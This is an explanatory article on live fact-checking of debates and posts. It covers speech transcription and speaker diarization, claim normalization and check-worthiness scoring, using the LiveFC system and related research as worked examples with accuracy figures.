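# Live fact-checking of broadcasts and online posts, and how it differs from tools that help one person check

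## What live fact-checking does and whom it serves

Live fact-checking means checking statements during the event in which people make them, or within minutes of it. Like other fact-checking, it tests public statements against evidence and tells people the result, but on a shorter deadline. The event can be a televised debate, a speech, a press conference or a stream of posts on a social network. Some organisations use teams of researchers, others use software that transcribes speech and looks for evidence, and many combine the two.

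Ordinary fact-checking is slow. In the first US presidential debate of 2020, Donald Trump said of manufacturing that he had "brought back 700,000 jobs" and that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had "brought back nothing". PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rated this false. Manufacturing gained about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic, and 916,000 under Obama, counting from the recovery after the Great Recession. To check the claim, a journalist has to find job figures for two administrations, judge the sources and decide which starting date makes a fair comparison. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, use the case to show why one check can take a professional several hours or days, by which time the broadcast is over. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, explains in *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation*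 (2025) that it works live to correct claims before they spread further.

### Claims, verdicts and measures of accuracy

An invented example can illustrate the whole process. In a televised debate, a minister says, "We built two hundred thousand homes last year, more than they ever did." Like Trump's remark about manufacturing, the claim gives a number and then a comparison with the other side.

A claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. The minister's sentence contains two, one about last year's total and one about the opposition's record, and the total could be right while the comparison is wrong. Neither is ready to check as spoken, because "we" could mean the government or every builder in the country, "last year" could be a calendar year or a financial one, and "they" doesn't name anyone. Much of the rest of a debate contains no claims. Guo and colleagues give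 two examples of statements nobody can check: "cubist art is beautiful", because it is subjective, and "I woke up at 7 am today", because the evidence is unavailable.

A check-worthy claim is factual and matters enough to spend effort on. "Water is wet" is factual but not worth checking. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking*, a 2024 survey, lists the factors that researchers commonly use: how popular the claim is, how much the public wants to know the answer, what effect the answer would have and whether it would arrive in time. The survey also notes that the judgement is subjective and depends on the topic and on who is interested. The minister's sentence would rank near the top in an election fought over housing, but might not be selected for checking in a debate about defence.

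The verdict is the conclusion about a claim, such as supported, disputed or not enough evidence. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for automated systems, because the software often does not assess the evidence itself. For example, if a search finds only a press release from the minister's own department repeating the figure of 200,000, a system could correctly call the claim supported even though nobody has checked the press release.

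Latency is the time between a statement and the result shown for it. Verum Signal, which rates claims made in US debates and press conferences, says in *Live press conferences, claim by claim* that it shows results "usually in under a minute". Full Fact's staff can be almost as quick, largely because politicians repeat themselves and the team keeps a document of claims it has already checked, with verdicts and sources. By polling day in the 2024 British general election, the document ran to 22,785 words. A latency figure therefore means little unless readers know how many of the claims had been checked before.

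Three numbers describe how accurate a system is. Suppose the housing debate contains 40 check-worthy claims. A system flags 50 statements, and 30 of those 50 are among the 40. Precision is the share of flagged items that are right: 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of right items that the system found: 30 out of 40, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

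The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system can't score well by maximizing only one of them. If the debate has 1,000 sentences and the system flags them all, recall is 1.00 but precision is 0.04. Their ordinary average would be 0.52, while F1 is about 0.08. Researchers score verdicts in the same way. They often report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, such as supported and refuted, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

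### From speech to published result

A live system for spoken events works in six steps. Transcription, also called speech recognition, turns the sound into text. Diarization identifies who is speaking at each moment, so that a minister's claim isn't attributed to an opponent. Claim selection picks out the claims worth checking and usually includes claim normalization, which rewrites a spoken sentence so that it makes sense out of context ("they" becomes the name of a party, "last year" becomes a date). Evidence retrieval searches the web, databases or archives for material that bears on the claim. It may also include claim matching, which links the claim to a published fact-check on the same point. The system or a human checker then reaches a verdict. Publication, the last step, releases the result with or without human review, in which a person first approves, changes or rejects it.

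Small errors add up along this chain. If each of the five steps before publication handled 95% of claims correctly, and errors at different steps were independent, only about 77% of claims would get through without an error. Transcription is especially important because every later step normally works from the text. *Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues* (2026) describes existing live systems as working entirely from the transcript, and reports an attempt to use the audio as well.

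The main technical example below is LiveFC, which Venktesh and Setty presented in *LiveFC* (2024). Venktesh works at Delft University of Technology; Setty works at the University of Stavanger and at Factiverse, a Norwegian company that sells fact-checking tools to newsrooms. LiveFC listens to a live audio stream and, within seconds, shows a running list of claims, each with its speaker, a verdict and the evidence. It follows the steps above fairly closely, but adds one before the search, in which a language model breaks each claim into questions. For the minister's sentence these might be "How many homes did builders complete last year?" and "What was the highest yearly total under the other party?" Venktesh and Setty ran the system on the first US presidential debate of 2024, and Danish fact-checkers at the organisation Tjekdet tried it during that year's European Parliament election. The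 published description is unusually complete, covering the models, the settings and the instructions to the language model, so LiveFC makes a better example than commercial services whose workings are harder to see.

### Three users of the output

The result of all this can go to a newsroom, to the public audience of a broadcast or platform, or to one person.

In a newsroom, live fact-checking software gives staff material to check and edit before publication. When Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer met in the first televised debate of the 2024 election, Full Fact's software supplied a transcript and flagged claims that looked like repeats. Between four and ten fact-checkers normally work on such an event, adding notes and verdicts to a shared document, while at least two editors decide what to write up and review the text before it goes out. The team published more than 20 posts that evening.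 If the software flags something silly, a fact-checker loses only a few seconds. Full Fact says over 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries use its tools daily.

Some live fact-checks go directly to the public. Between 30 September and 28 October 2026, Verum Signal covered 25 debates in 12 US states, most of them as they aired, and published ratings for 1,212 claims, naming the speaker and sources for each. Its season summary, *The 2026 debates, claim by claim*, reports that 43 ratings, about 3.5%, changed after review. That figure is best read as a minimum, since the service describes reviewing only flagged ratings. On platforms such as X, the result may be a Community Note, a short correction or addition that appears under a post when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

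In live fact-checking, someone chooses which claim to check, and the newsroom and the public see the same verdict in the same wording. A mistake reaches the whole audience, but so does the correction, and a minister's staff can call the newsroom to complain about a verdict.

Unlike live fact-checking, a personal verification tool checks something for one person, at that person's request or on that person's device, such as a chatbot that someone asks "is this true?" or a phone that warns its owner about a scam call. A viewer who types a minister's claim into a chatbot has already chosen which claim to check and may have left out the context. Because the answer is private, another viewer who words the question differently may get a different answer without either of them knowing.

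Researchers have often been vague about which of these people they are building for. In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) reviewed the intended uses described in 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking. In 18% of the papers, the aim was to help journalists write fact-checks. In 8%, it was to help people judge what they read or watch, through a layer of information over other media or a website for testing claims. In 56%, the intended use was too vague to assess, such as identifying misinformation with no explanation of what would happen next. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that such vagueness encourages overclaiming, and the worked example above supports them. A precision of 0.60 might suit an editor skimming a list, but on live television it would mean that four in ten of the items on screen should not be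 there.

### From pop-up checks to language models

The idea of automatic checks on television came from readers of PolitiFact, who began asking to see its fact-checks pop up during live broadcasts soon after the journalist Bill Adair started it in 2007. Adair made a PowerPoint mock-up in which PolitiFact's rating dial interrupted a campaign advertisement. A working version took 12 years, as he recounts in *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* (2021), because it needed political video to move onto the web and a large store of past fact-checks that software could search. The store came from ClaimReview, a system of tags for fact-check articles that Adair's team at Duke University created with partners including Google.

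Several prototypes appeared between 2017 and 2021. ClaimBuster, from the University of Texas at Arlington, picked out claims worth checking, sent queries to Google and the question-answering service Wolfram Alpha, and compared new claims with old ones, according to *Automated Fact Checking in the News Room* (2019). Full Fact built an experimental tool that spotted claims in television subtitles, retrieved earlier checks and tested some new claims against official data. Duke's FactStream app relied on journalists instead. It debuted at the State of the Union address in January 2018 with checks from PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and The Washington Post. Adair's *What we learned during our experiment with live fact-checking* (2018) reports 32 checks during the speech and the opposition's reply. Duke's later system, Squash, showed related checks automatically within seconds, though Adair judged in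 2021 that it was not quite ready for general use.

These tools were better at finding claims than at judging whether they were true. By 2022 the Spanish fact-checking site Newtral was using software to follow the Twitter accounts of 400 politicians. Its technology chief told a conference panel that this saved 90% of the time spent on political monitoring, as Abels reported in *What is the future of automated fact-checking?* (2022). The Reuters Institute's 2018 factsheet, *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking*, found that much of the work of checking claims needed a judgement and a sensitivity to context that "remains far out of reach".

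Language models with web search have since closed much of that gap. Claim matching fails when no one has checked the claim before, but a language model can write its own search queries and read the results. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes one such system, RealTiCheck, which reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on standard test sets. Seven professional fact-checkers hired for the study also judged 174 claims less than 24 hours old. At a strict setting for how much of the evidence had to agree, the professionals agreed with 88% of RealTiCheck's "supported" verdicts. A looser setting balanced precision and recall better, so a newsroom could use the strict setting on a quiet day and the looser one on election night, when it wants to cover more claims.

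In the same month, the digital-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield left an AI agent running overnight on 82 photographs circulating on X. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), he described the results as "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". The agent had all night, and RealTiCheck is meant for decisions that people must make within hours. In a debate, claims are spoken, and the next one comes within seconds.

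## Turning live speech into text with the right speaker attached

LiveFC saves time by running its first two steps, transcription and diarization, at the same time. It sends the audio stream to a separate component for each, then joins the two results by their timestamps.

### From sound to timestamped words

LiveFC receives a broadcast as a series of short audio segments, a common format for internet video. An encoder passes them to Whisper Live, an open-source program that runs OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper on live sound. Whisper Live first uses voice activity detection to find the parts of the audio that contain speech, and sends only those parts to the model. Venktesh and Setty say this step improves the transcripts and reduces computation.

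The model, whisper-large-v3, turns sound directly into text. Older recognizers used separate components to identify speech sounds, match them to written words and judge which words were likely to follow one another. Modern systems do all of this in one model, which picks the most probable sequence of words for the sounds (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026, *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*). Their mistakes can therefore read as good English.

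A live system also has to detect when a sentence has ended, which engineers call endpointing. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), once the software estimates that a speaker has probably finished, it finalizes the text so far and starts afresh. Pauses can mislead the software. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) notes that speakers slow down and hesitate before surprising words, so one claim can be split across two stretches of sound. If a minister pauses before "two hundred thousand", the software may put "We built" in one piece and the number in the next. *CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) describes a live checker of spoken legal and medical claims that closes a passage only after a pause of 3.5 seconds or at 35 words. That should keep more sentences whole, though the check starts later.

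OpenAI also did not design Whisper for streaming. It processes clips of up to 30 seconds, so live software has to feed it successive pieces of audio and join the resulting text. A badly placed cut can split a figure such as "two hundred thousand" between two pieces.

### How accurate live transcription is now

The standard measure of transcription accuracy is word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. An error rate of 5% is roughly what people mean by 95% accuracy.

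Newer models are more accurate than whisper-large-v3, the one in LiveFC. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compare 86 systems in *Open ASR Leaderboard*. In their figures for March 2026, whisper-large-v3 had an average word error rate of 7.44% on short English recordings, while the best system, Cohere Labs Transcribe, had 5.42%. Both had the complete recording to work with. For live sound, Banfic, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 configurations at Microsoft in *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR*. They chose Nvidia's Nemotron Speech Streaming, which carries forward a stored summary of the preceding seconds. Its average error rate was 7.07% with the whole recording and 7.28% live with a delay of 0.56 seconds, which makes it about as accurate live as Whisper is with a finished file.

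The amount of earlier audio a model stores affects its accuracy. When Banfic and colleagues cut Nemotron's history from 5.6 seconds to 1.12 and kept the delay the same, its error rate on European Parliament speeches rose from 7.69% to 12.49%. Models designed for finished recordings also become much less accurate when they receive sound in pieces. The error rate of Nvidia's Parakeet rose from 6.32% to 9.22% even in the best case.

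Average error rates on standard test sets are a poor guide to how well software will transcribe a particular politician. Harrington and colleagues recorded thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester in a quiet room, each with his own microphone, and transcribed them with a variant of Whisper. Even in these good conditions, errors made up around 10% of the transcripts. The software transcribed "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16, and its errors included "Brazil" and "profile".

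Besides English, the leaderboard covers only German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Whisper's average error rate on these was 4.81%, and that of the best system, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, was 2.67%, but the recordings are of people reading aloud, which is much easier to transcribe than debate. Transcription can also work well for smaller languages if someone builds a system for them. Pražák, Kunešová and Psutka (2025), in *Lightweight Target-Speaker-Based Overlap Transcription for Practical Streaming ASR*, work with a company that transcribes more than 50 Czech and Slovak television and radio channels around the clock, with an average error rate slightly above 3%.

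Overlapping speech remains the hardest case, and it is common in debates. Pražák and colleagues tested their system on ten hours of Czech television debates, chosen for heated argument, in which people talked over each other almost 16% of the time. The word error rate was 3.74% when one person was speaking and 68.00% when several were. They then added a small detector for overlap and a second model that uses a sample of one person's voice to transcribe only that person. The software runs the second model once for each recent speaker. This reduced the error rate in overlapping passages to 35.78% but required 44% more computing.

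When people talk over each other, much of the damage to the transcript is missing words. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports that a commercial recognizer deleted close to 40% of the words in overlapping English speech and recovered only about 18% of what the second speaker said. It gives no equivalent figures for Greek, for lack of comparable recordings. The transcript doesn't show where words were deleted, so a fact-checker who reads only the text has no reason to suspect that, for example, an opposition spokesperson also spoke.

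### Working out who is speaking

For diarization, LiveFC adapts the method in *Overlap-aware low-latency online speaker diarization based on end-to-end local segmentation* (Coria, Bredin and colleagues, 2021). Every 500 milliseconds, the software processes a rolling buffer of the latest five seconds of sound, so most moments of the debate pass through it ten times. A neural network estimates the probability that each voice in the buffer is active at each instant. LiveFC counts a voice as active if this probability exceeds 0.65, a threshold Venktesh and Setty chose to reduce false positives. Two voices can pass the threshold at once, so the method can represent an interruption.

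The network's labels hold only within one buffer. The minister may be voice 1 now and voice 2 half a second later, even though the two buffers share four and a half seconds of sound. To follow people through the whole debate, the software turns each active voice into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds. Two samples of one person's voice should give embeddings that lie close together. For each person it has already found, the software stores a centroid, which combines that person's earlier embeddings. It then matches the voices in the buffer to the centroids with this formula:

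m* = arg min (over m in M) of Σᵢ d(m(i), seᵢ)

Here seᵢ is the embedding of the i-th active voice, m is a possible matching of voices to centroids, and m(i) is the centroid assigned to voice i. The function d gives the distance between the embedding and the centroid. M is the set of permitted matchings, which excludes any that assign two voices to the same centroid. The formula selects m*, the permitted matching with the smallest total distance.

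Suppose the buffer contains voices A and B, and the software has stored centroids for the minister and the opposition spokesperson. A lies 0.30 from the minister and 0.50 from the spokesperson. B lies 0.35 from the minister and 0.60 from the spokesperson. Both are closest to the minister, but the network has already found two different people, so they can't both be the minister. Matching A to the minister and B to the spokesperson gives a total distance of 0.90. The reverse gives 0.85, which is smaller, so the software labels B as the minister and A as the spokesperson. The margin is small enough that a cough or a raised voice could reverse the result.

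If a voice lies more than 0.75 from every stored centroid, LiveFC treats it as a new speaker and stores a new centroid. A lower threshold could split one speaker into two when he starts to shout, and a higher one could merge a new speaker with an earlier one. Coria and colleagues update a centroid only after a voice has been active for long enough, because very short samples are unreliable.

The usual measure is the diarization error rate, which adds up missed speech, false detections and speech credited to the wrong speaker, as a share of all speaking time. On recorded meetings, Coria and colleagues' live method had an error rate of 30.4% with a one-second delay and 27.5% with a five-second delay, compared with 19.9% for a system that could process the whole recording. Most of the gap came from confusing speakers, which made up 12.4% of speaking time for the live method at five seconds and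 4.7% for the other system.

Newer systems are faster, and some handle many speakers better. The system in *FASTDIAR* (Torgashov and Köpüklü, 2026) produces an embedding every 80 milliseconds from the last two seconds of sound, using a single processor thread. The paper reports that accuracy falls much less as speakers join than it does in systems that rely on a stored cache. *eDIAR* (2026) reports that Streaming Sortformer, a recent diarization network with four slots for speakers, fails once more than four people take part, which would rule it out for a seven-party leaders' debate.

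Overlapping speech is the main obstacle here too. In *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026), error on recorded meetings fell from 13.7% to 6.6% when the researchers gave the software the true number of people speaking at each moment. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) tested five commercial services on office meetings in which about 30% of the speech overlapped. Four of them showed almost none of the overlap in their output because they attached a single speaker to each word or passage.

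Diarization produces only labels such as "speaker 1", so someone still has to supply the names. A newsroom knows who will be on stage and can store voice samples in advance, but those samples need to be clean. Vispute and colleagues found that the combined error rate for words and speakers across 20 meetings rose from 41% to 68% when the software built its voice profiles from audio that included overlapping speech.

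### Which errors change a verdict

If a speech-to-text system got 95% of words right and its errors were independent, a 20-word sentence would have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing no errors. In a debate of 1,000 such sentences, roughly 640 would contain at least one.

In practice, transcription errors cluster. If 1,000 wrong words fall five to a sentence, they spoil 200 sentences, rather than the 1,000 they would spoil if spread one to a sentence. One reason for clustering is that bad conditions, such as an interruption, last for several words. In the Czech debates, the published error rates imply that about 86% of the original system's mistakes fell in passages where speakers overlapped. Another reason is that speech-recognition models use neighbouring words to predict each word, so one wrong word can cause others. In Harrington and colleagues' recordings, "he's getting towards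 his thirties" became "it's going to all just us that". The transcript may therefore be nearly perfect for a calm opening statement but nonsense for the angriest exchange, which may well hold the claims people most want checked.

Errors that leave a sensible sentence are more dangerous than those that produce nonsense, because they are harder to notice. Word error rate gives these more dangerous errors no extra weight. The minister's sentence, "We built two hundred thousand homes last year, more than they ever did", has 13 words. Suppose the official total is 198,000. The table shows three ways the software might get the sentence wrong.

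| Output | Wrong words | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| "We built a hundred thousand homes last year, more than they ever did" | 1 | The software compares 100,000 with 198,000 and disputes a claim that was about right |
| "We built two hundred thousand homes last year, and more than they ever did" | 1 | None |
| Correct words, credited to the opposition's spokesperson | 0 | "We" and "they" swap meanings, and the software looks up the wrong party's record |

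The first two outputs have the same word error rate, 7.7%. If the official total had been 100,000, the first error would instead have made a false boast look supported. The third output has no word errors, but its claim is now about a different government.

Speech-to-text software often gets names and numbers wrong. *OSynth* (2026), a study of meeting transcripts, found that names, numbers and technical terms accounted for about two thirds of the errors it classified. Giving the software a list of expected names and jargon corrected many of the names but helped much less with the numbers. That is a problem for political fact-checking, because a newsroom can list the candidates and their constituencies before a debate but not the figures they will use.

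A lost or added negation reverses a claim. Harrington and colleagues found "I did look at that" transcribed as "I didn't look at that". In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how transcription errors affect text written from the transcript. They added background noise to 272 simulated medical consultations, transcribed them with the same Whisper version that LiveFC uses and had a language model write clinical notes from the transcripts. Mild, steady noise raised the word error rate only slightly, from 16.54% to 17.25%, but doubled the share of notes with a potentially dangerous error, from 13.6% to 27.2%. One transcript changed "flights of stairs" to "steps", and another dropped the word "don't". The study covered consultations rather than political speech, but most live fact-checking systems also rely on a transcript.

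Human reviewers often miss these errors. In Harrington and colleagues' study, 88.5% of substituted words changed the original meaning, and about a quarter of all substitutions did so while still making sense and sounding like the words spoken. Despite their extensive phonetic training, the researchers missed several errors in their first rounds of correction. They suspect that reading a transcript while listening influences what a person hears. In a related pilot study, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns. Pronoun errors are easy to overlook, but swapping "we" and "they" changes whose record the minister seems to be talking about.

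Crediting a claim to the wrong person is worse than missing it. Vispute and colleagues point out that a misattributed word can attach a statement to somebody who never made it, while a lost word leaves a gap in the record. On live television, this could mean accusing the wrong candidate of a falsehood. The risk is highest when one speaker takes over from another, because LiveFC matches words to speakers by time and a small timing error can move the last words of one answer into the next. When a stretch of speech is almost equally close to two speakers' centroids, a system could leave the name blank for a person to fill in.

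### Subtitles, speed and delay

A newsroom can avoid transcription by reading the broadcaster's subtitles, as Full Fact's early experimental tool did. Subtitles take little computing to process, and a human subtitler may well get the names right, but they are less reliable for exact wording. Pražák and colleagues had more than 10,000 hours of broadcasts that people had transcribed for editorial use, but the text was not verbatim and some of it had words in a different order. They kept about 6,500 hours for training. Exact wording and speaker identity are better reasons to use audio than the other information it carries, which seems to help only slightly in picking out claims. Ivanov, Koychev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates, Speeches, and Interviews Using Audio Data*, ranked sentences from US political events by whether they deserved a check. Adding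 audio to a text model raised its score from 37.15 to 38.17 out of 100.

With audio, the next choice is how long the transcription model should wait before it commits to a word. These are Banfic and colleagues' word error rates for Nemotron at different delays:

| Delay | Average of eight English test sets | Meetings | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 s | 8.91% | 17.76% | 8.24% |
| 0.16 s | 8.04% | 14.82% | 7.79% |
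| 0.56 s | 7.28% | 11.80% | 7.69% |
| 5.6 s | 7.10% | 11.31% | 7.47% |
| Whole recording | 7.07% | 11.16% | 7.48% |

Waiting half a second removes a third of the errors on meetings, and waiting ten times longer removes very few more. Newer models still trade accuracy for speed. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports a display time below 300 milliseconds, but with about 14% more errors in English than the same model makes without streaming. Those extra errors may be acceptable in captions for deaf viewers, but a fact-checking system that needs several seconds to find evidence has little reason to accept them.

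A broadcaster can also delay the whole feed so that the checking finishes before the audience hears the claim. Judging by the table, a few extra seconds would probably do little to make the transcribed words more accurate, but would do more for the speaker labels. Coria and colleagues' error rate for speaker labels fell by about three percentage points when the delay increased from one second to five. A longer delay would also give a person time to replay the audio and check a number or a "didn't" before anyone acts on it.

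Some developers prefer to have a language model remove hesitations and repair odd phrases in the transcript. Forcha and colleagues instead pass Whisper's raw text to the next stage, because a model that rewrites a sentence can change the claim before anyone checks it. LiveFC uses a language model to rewrite each sentence, so an editor who relies on it needs to see the original wording, and preferably hear the original audio, next to the rewritten claim.

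## Choosing which statements to check

Live fact-checking depends on choosing which claims to check, because a debate can contain far more than people can review. In the first US presidential debate of 2024, which lasted 90 minutes, LiveFC identified 691 claims, 352 by Donald Trump and 339 by Joe Biden, or nearly eight a minute. PolitiFact's journalists checked 30. If each check took three hours, one person would need about a year of full-time work to check all 691. Software can search for evidence on all of them, but an editor who wanted to approve each result before the next one arrived would have less than eight seconds.

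LiveFC's list included all 30 of PolitiFact's claims. Venktesh and Setty present the hundreds of extra claims as an advantage of automation, but concede that some were false positives or too minor to matter. They removed these afterwards but don't report how many there were. A tool that flagged every sentence in the debate would also have found all 30, so the match with PolitiFact is weak evidence that LiveFC selects claims well.

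### Making a spoken sentence checkable

LiveFC rewrites sentences before selecting which ones to check. It splits the transcript into sentences and passes them to Mistral-7b, a small open language model, for claim normalization. It prompts the model to rephrase the text formally, cut redundant words, keep quotations as far as possible, and replace pronouns and vague dates with what they refer to.

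The order makes sense because the classifier that comes next judges each sentence without its context. People sometimes find this hard too. For *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020) paid people to label sentences from US presidential debates and gave them a button that showed the four preceding sentences. The labelers pressed it about 14% of the time.

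The minister's sentence, "We built two hundred thousand homes last year, more than they ever did", becomes two claims:

- Builders completed 200,000 homes in England in the last financial year.
- Builders completed more homes in England in the last financial year than in any single year under the previous government.

In this version, "we" means all builders in England, "last year" means the financial year and "more than they ever did" means more than in the best single year. Each choice can change the verdict. If builders completed 198,000 homes in the financial year but 180,000 in the calendar year, the minister's figure is about right for the financial year but 11% too high for the calendar year.

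The model needs the speaker's name, the date of the broadcast and some of the earlier debate to make these choices. LiveFC's published instruction has a single slot for the text, so the quality of the rewriting depends on how much context the software puts there. With only the sentence, the model would have to guess who "they" are. LiveFC also classifies whole sentences, so the minister's two claims would share one verdict unless the rewriting separated them.

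Most public evidence on normalization, which means rewriting a statement as the kind of claim a fact-checker would write, comes from social media posts. The CheckThat! Lab is an annual competition in which research teams run their systems on the same data. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2025) describes how 18 teams normalized posts in 20 languages. One German post complained that the country had the lowest average income, the lowest pensions and the stupidest voters. The normalized claim kept the complaints about income and pensions and dropped the insult.

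The lab scored each output from 0 to 1 with METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a fact-checker's version. One team came first in all seven languages for which the organisers supplied no training data, with scores from 0.13 in Korean to 0.53 in Telugu. The team generated several versions by different methods and kept the one closest in meaning to their average. A team that included Factiverse came fifth of 17 in English.

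Low METEOR scores don't necessarily mean bad rewriting, because a correct claim in different words also scores low. Some of the reference versions are questionable too. For example, one English post listed diseases that still have no vaccine, to cast doubt on the Covid-19 vaccine. The reference claim is that this history should deter people from getting that vaccine, which is advice, and it omits the post's checkable statements, such as that no vaccine exists for the common cold.

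### Scoring claims, from ClaimBuster to language models

Deciding whether a claim matters enough to check is harder than deciding whether it is factual. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) asks whether an ordinary person might reasonably question if the claim is true. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as check-worthy if it has implications for society, is disputed, could change opinions or behaviour, or comes from an influential source. The last criterion is of little use in a leaders' debate, where every speaker is influential.

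ClaimBuster set the pattern for automatic scoring in 2015. Its classifier used word frequencies, parts of speech and the names of people and places to give each sentence a check-worthiness score between 0 and 1. Arslan and colleagues describe its developers' full dataset of 23,533 sentences that candidates spoke in general-election debates between 1960 and 2016. Coders classed about 24% of the sentences as check-worthy factual claims, such as "When they tried to reduce taxes, he voted against that 127 times", 10% as unimportant facts, such as "I am a son of a Methodist minister", and 66% as containing no factual claim, such as the opinion "I think the Head Start program is a great program".

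ClaimBuster scored sentences in isolation. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that also took into account whether the speaker named the opponent, whether the audience applauded or laughed, and whether the sentence contradicted something said earlier. Trump's "I didn't say nuclear" is worth checking mainly because Hillary Clinton had just said that he did. At least one news outlet had checked 60% of the 50 sentences that the system ranked highest in each debate, compared with about 40% for ClaimBuster. The comparison somewhat favours the newer system, because it was trained on the outlets' choices and ClaimBuster was not.

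Developers build later systems by fine-tuning a language model, which means taking a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and training it further on labelled examples. The CheckThat! Lab last ranked systems for check-worthiness in 2024. Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues (2024) report in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation* that the best F1 on check-worthy items was 0.802 for English debate sentences, 0.732 for Dutch posts and 0.569 for Arabic posts. The English winner was a fine-tuned Llama 2 model that took a majority vote over five runs. The 2026 lab has no check-worthiness task, although Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, still describe check-worthiness as the first step of fact-checking.

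LiveFC also uses a fine-tuned classifier, based on a multilingual model called XLM-RoBERTa-Large. Venktesh and Setty report a macro-F1 of 0.899 for it, against 0.695 for GPT-4. The classifier got 90 of only 100 test sentences right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The test sentences and some of the training data came from Factiverse's own production system. GPT-4's instructions were to decide whether a search engine could verify the text, and they included "Apple's CEO is Tim Cook" as an example of a yes. Nobody needs to check that fact, so some of GPT-4's mistakes may have come from the instructions. OpenAI has also long since replaced GPT-4.

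Hyben and colleagues found a similar gap on a larger scale. Their best fine-tuned model was right on 92% of test items in 16 languages, while the best of 15 general language models, working without examples, was right on 79%. The models were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fine-tuned model would do worse in a live debate, for two reasons. The formal check-worthy items came from fact-checking material and the formal items not worth checking came from Wikipedia, so a model could score well partly by recognizing the style. Accuracy also fell from 97% on formal text to under 88% on informal text, which is closer to speech.

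Research from Factiverse found that newer language models outperformed the company's own fine-tuned classifier. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, Venktesh and Setty, 2026) compares that production classifier, also an XLM-RoBERTa-Large model, with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and the small open model Gemma 3 4B. The language models received six examples in their instructions. The table gives weighted F1, which averages the scores for the two classes in proportion to their size, before and after the researchers' proposed correction.

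| Model | 2016 debates | 2016 debates, corrected | CheckThat! 2024 data | CheckThat! 2024 data, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.843 | 0.846 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.855 | 0.899 |
| Factiverse's classifier | 0.789 | 0.820 | 0.754 | 0.837 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.568 | 0.760 | 0.688 | 0.827 |

Because most sentences aren't worth checking, weighted F1 mainly reflects how well a model filters those out. On the check-worthy sentences from the 2016 debates, Factiverse's classifier had an F1 of 0.505, against 0.685 for GPT-5.2. The Factiverse classifier's F1 is about 0.70 when both classes count equally, as in the LiveFC test. That figure comes from 2,740 sentences, so it is a better guide to performance in a debate than the 0.899 from LiveFC's 100.

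The correction uses a store of sentences that people have already labelled. For each new sentence, the software finds the k most similar stored ones and measures how far the model's scores for those were from the human labels:

corrected score = model's score + (1/k) × Σ (human label − model's score for that stored sentence)

Suppose a model scores a sentence 0.80. The sentence's three nearest neighbours have scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.80, and people labelled them 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting each score from its label gives −0.90, −0.70 and +0.20, which average about −0.47. Adding that average to 0.80 gives a corrected score of 0.33, below the threshold of 0.5, so the software drops the sentence. The method can fail when the model's errors on the neighbours differ from its error on the sentence. Coders judged "I have no loans from Russia" check-worthy, but Gemma scored it 0.30 and the correction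 lowered that to −0.33.

Amatya and colleagues want to improve small models because running a large one on every incoming sentence is too expensive and slow for a service that continuously scans news, debates and posts. Cost matters much less for a single debate, which has only 1,000 to 1,400 sentences, so a newsroom could reasonably use a large model on debate night and a small one the rest of the year.

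### Why many flags are wasted

Even a good classifier produces many useless flags when few sentences are worth checking. Suppose a debate has 1,000 sentences, 100 of them worth checking, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 sentences worth checking and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so half of its 180 flags are useless.

| Classifier | Good flags | Wasted flags | Precision | Claims missed |
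|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 90%, false-positive rate 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 |
| Recall 90%, false-positive rate 57% | 90 | 513 | 15% | 10 |
| Recall 60%, false-positive rate 2% | 60 | 18 | 77% | 40 |

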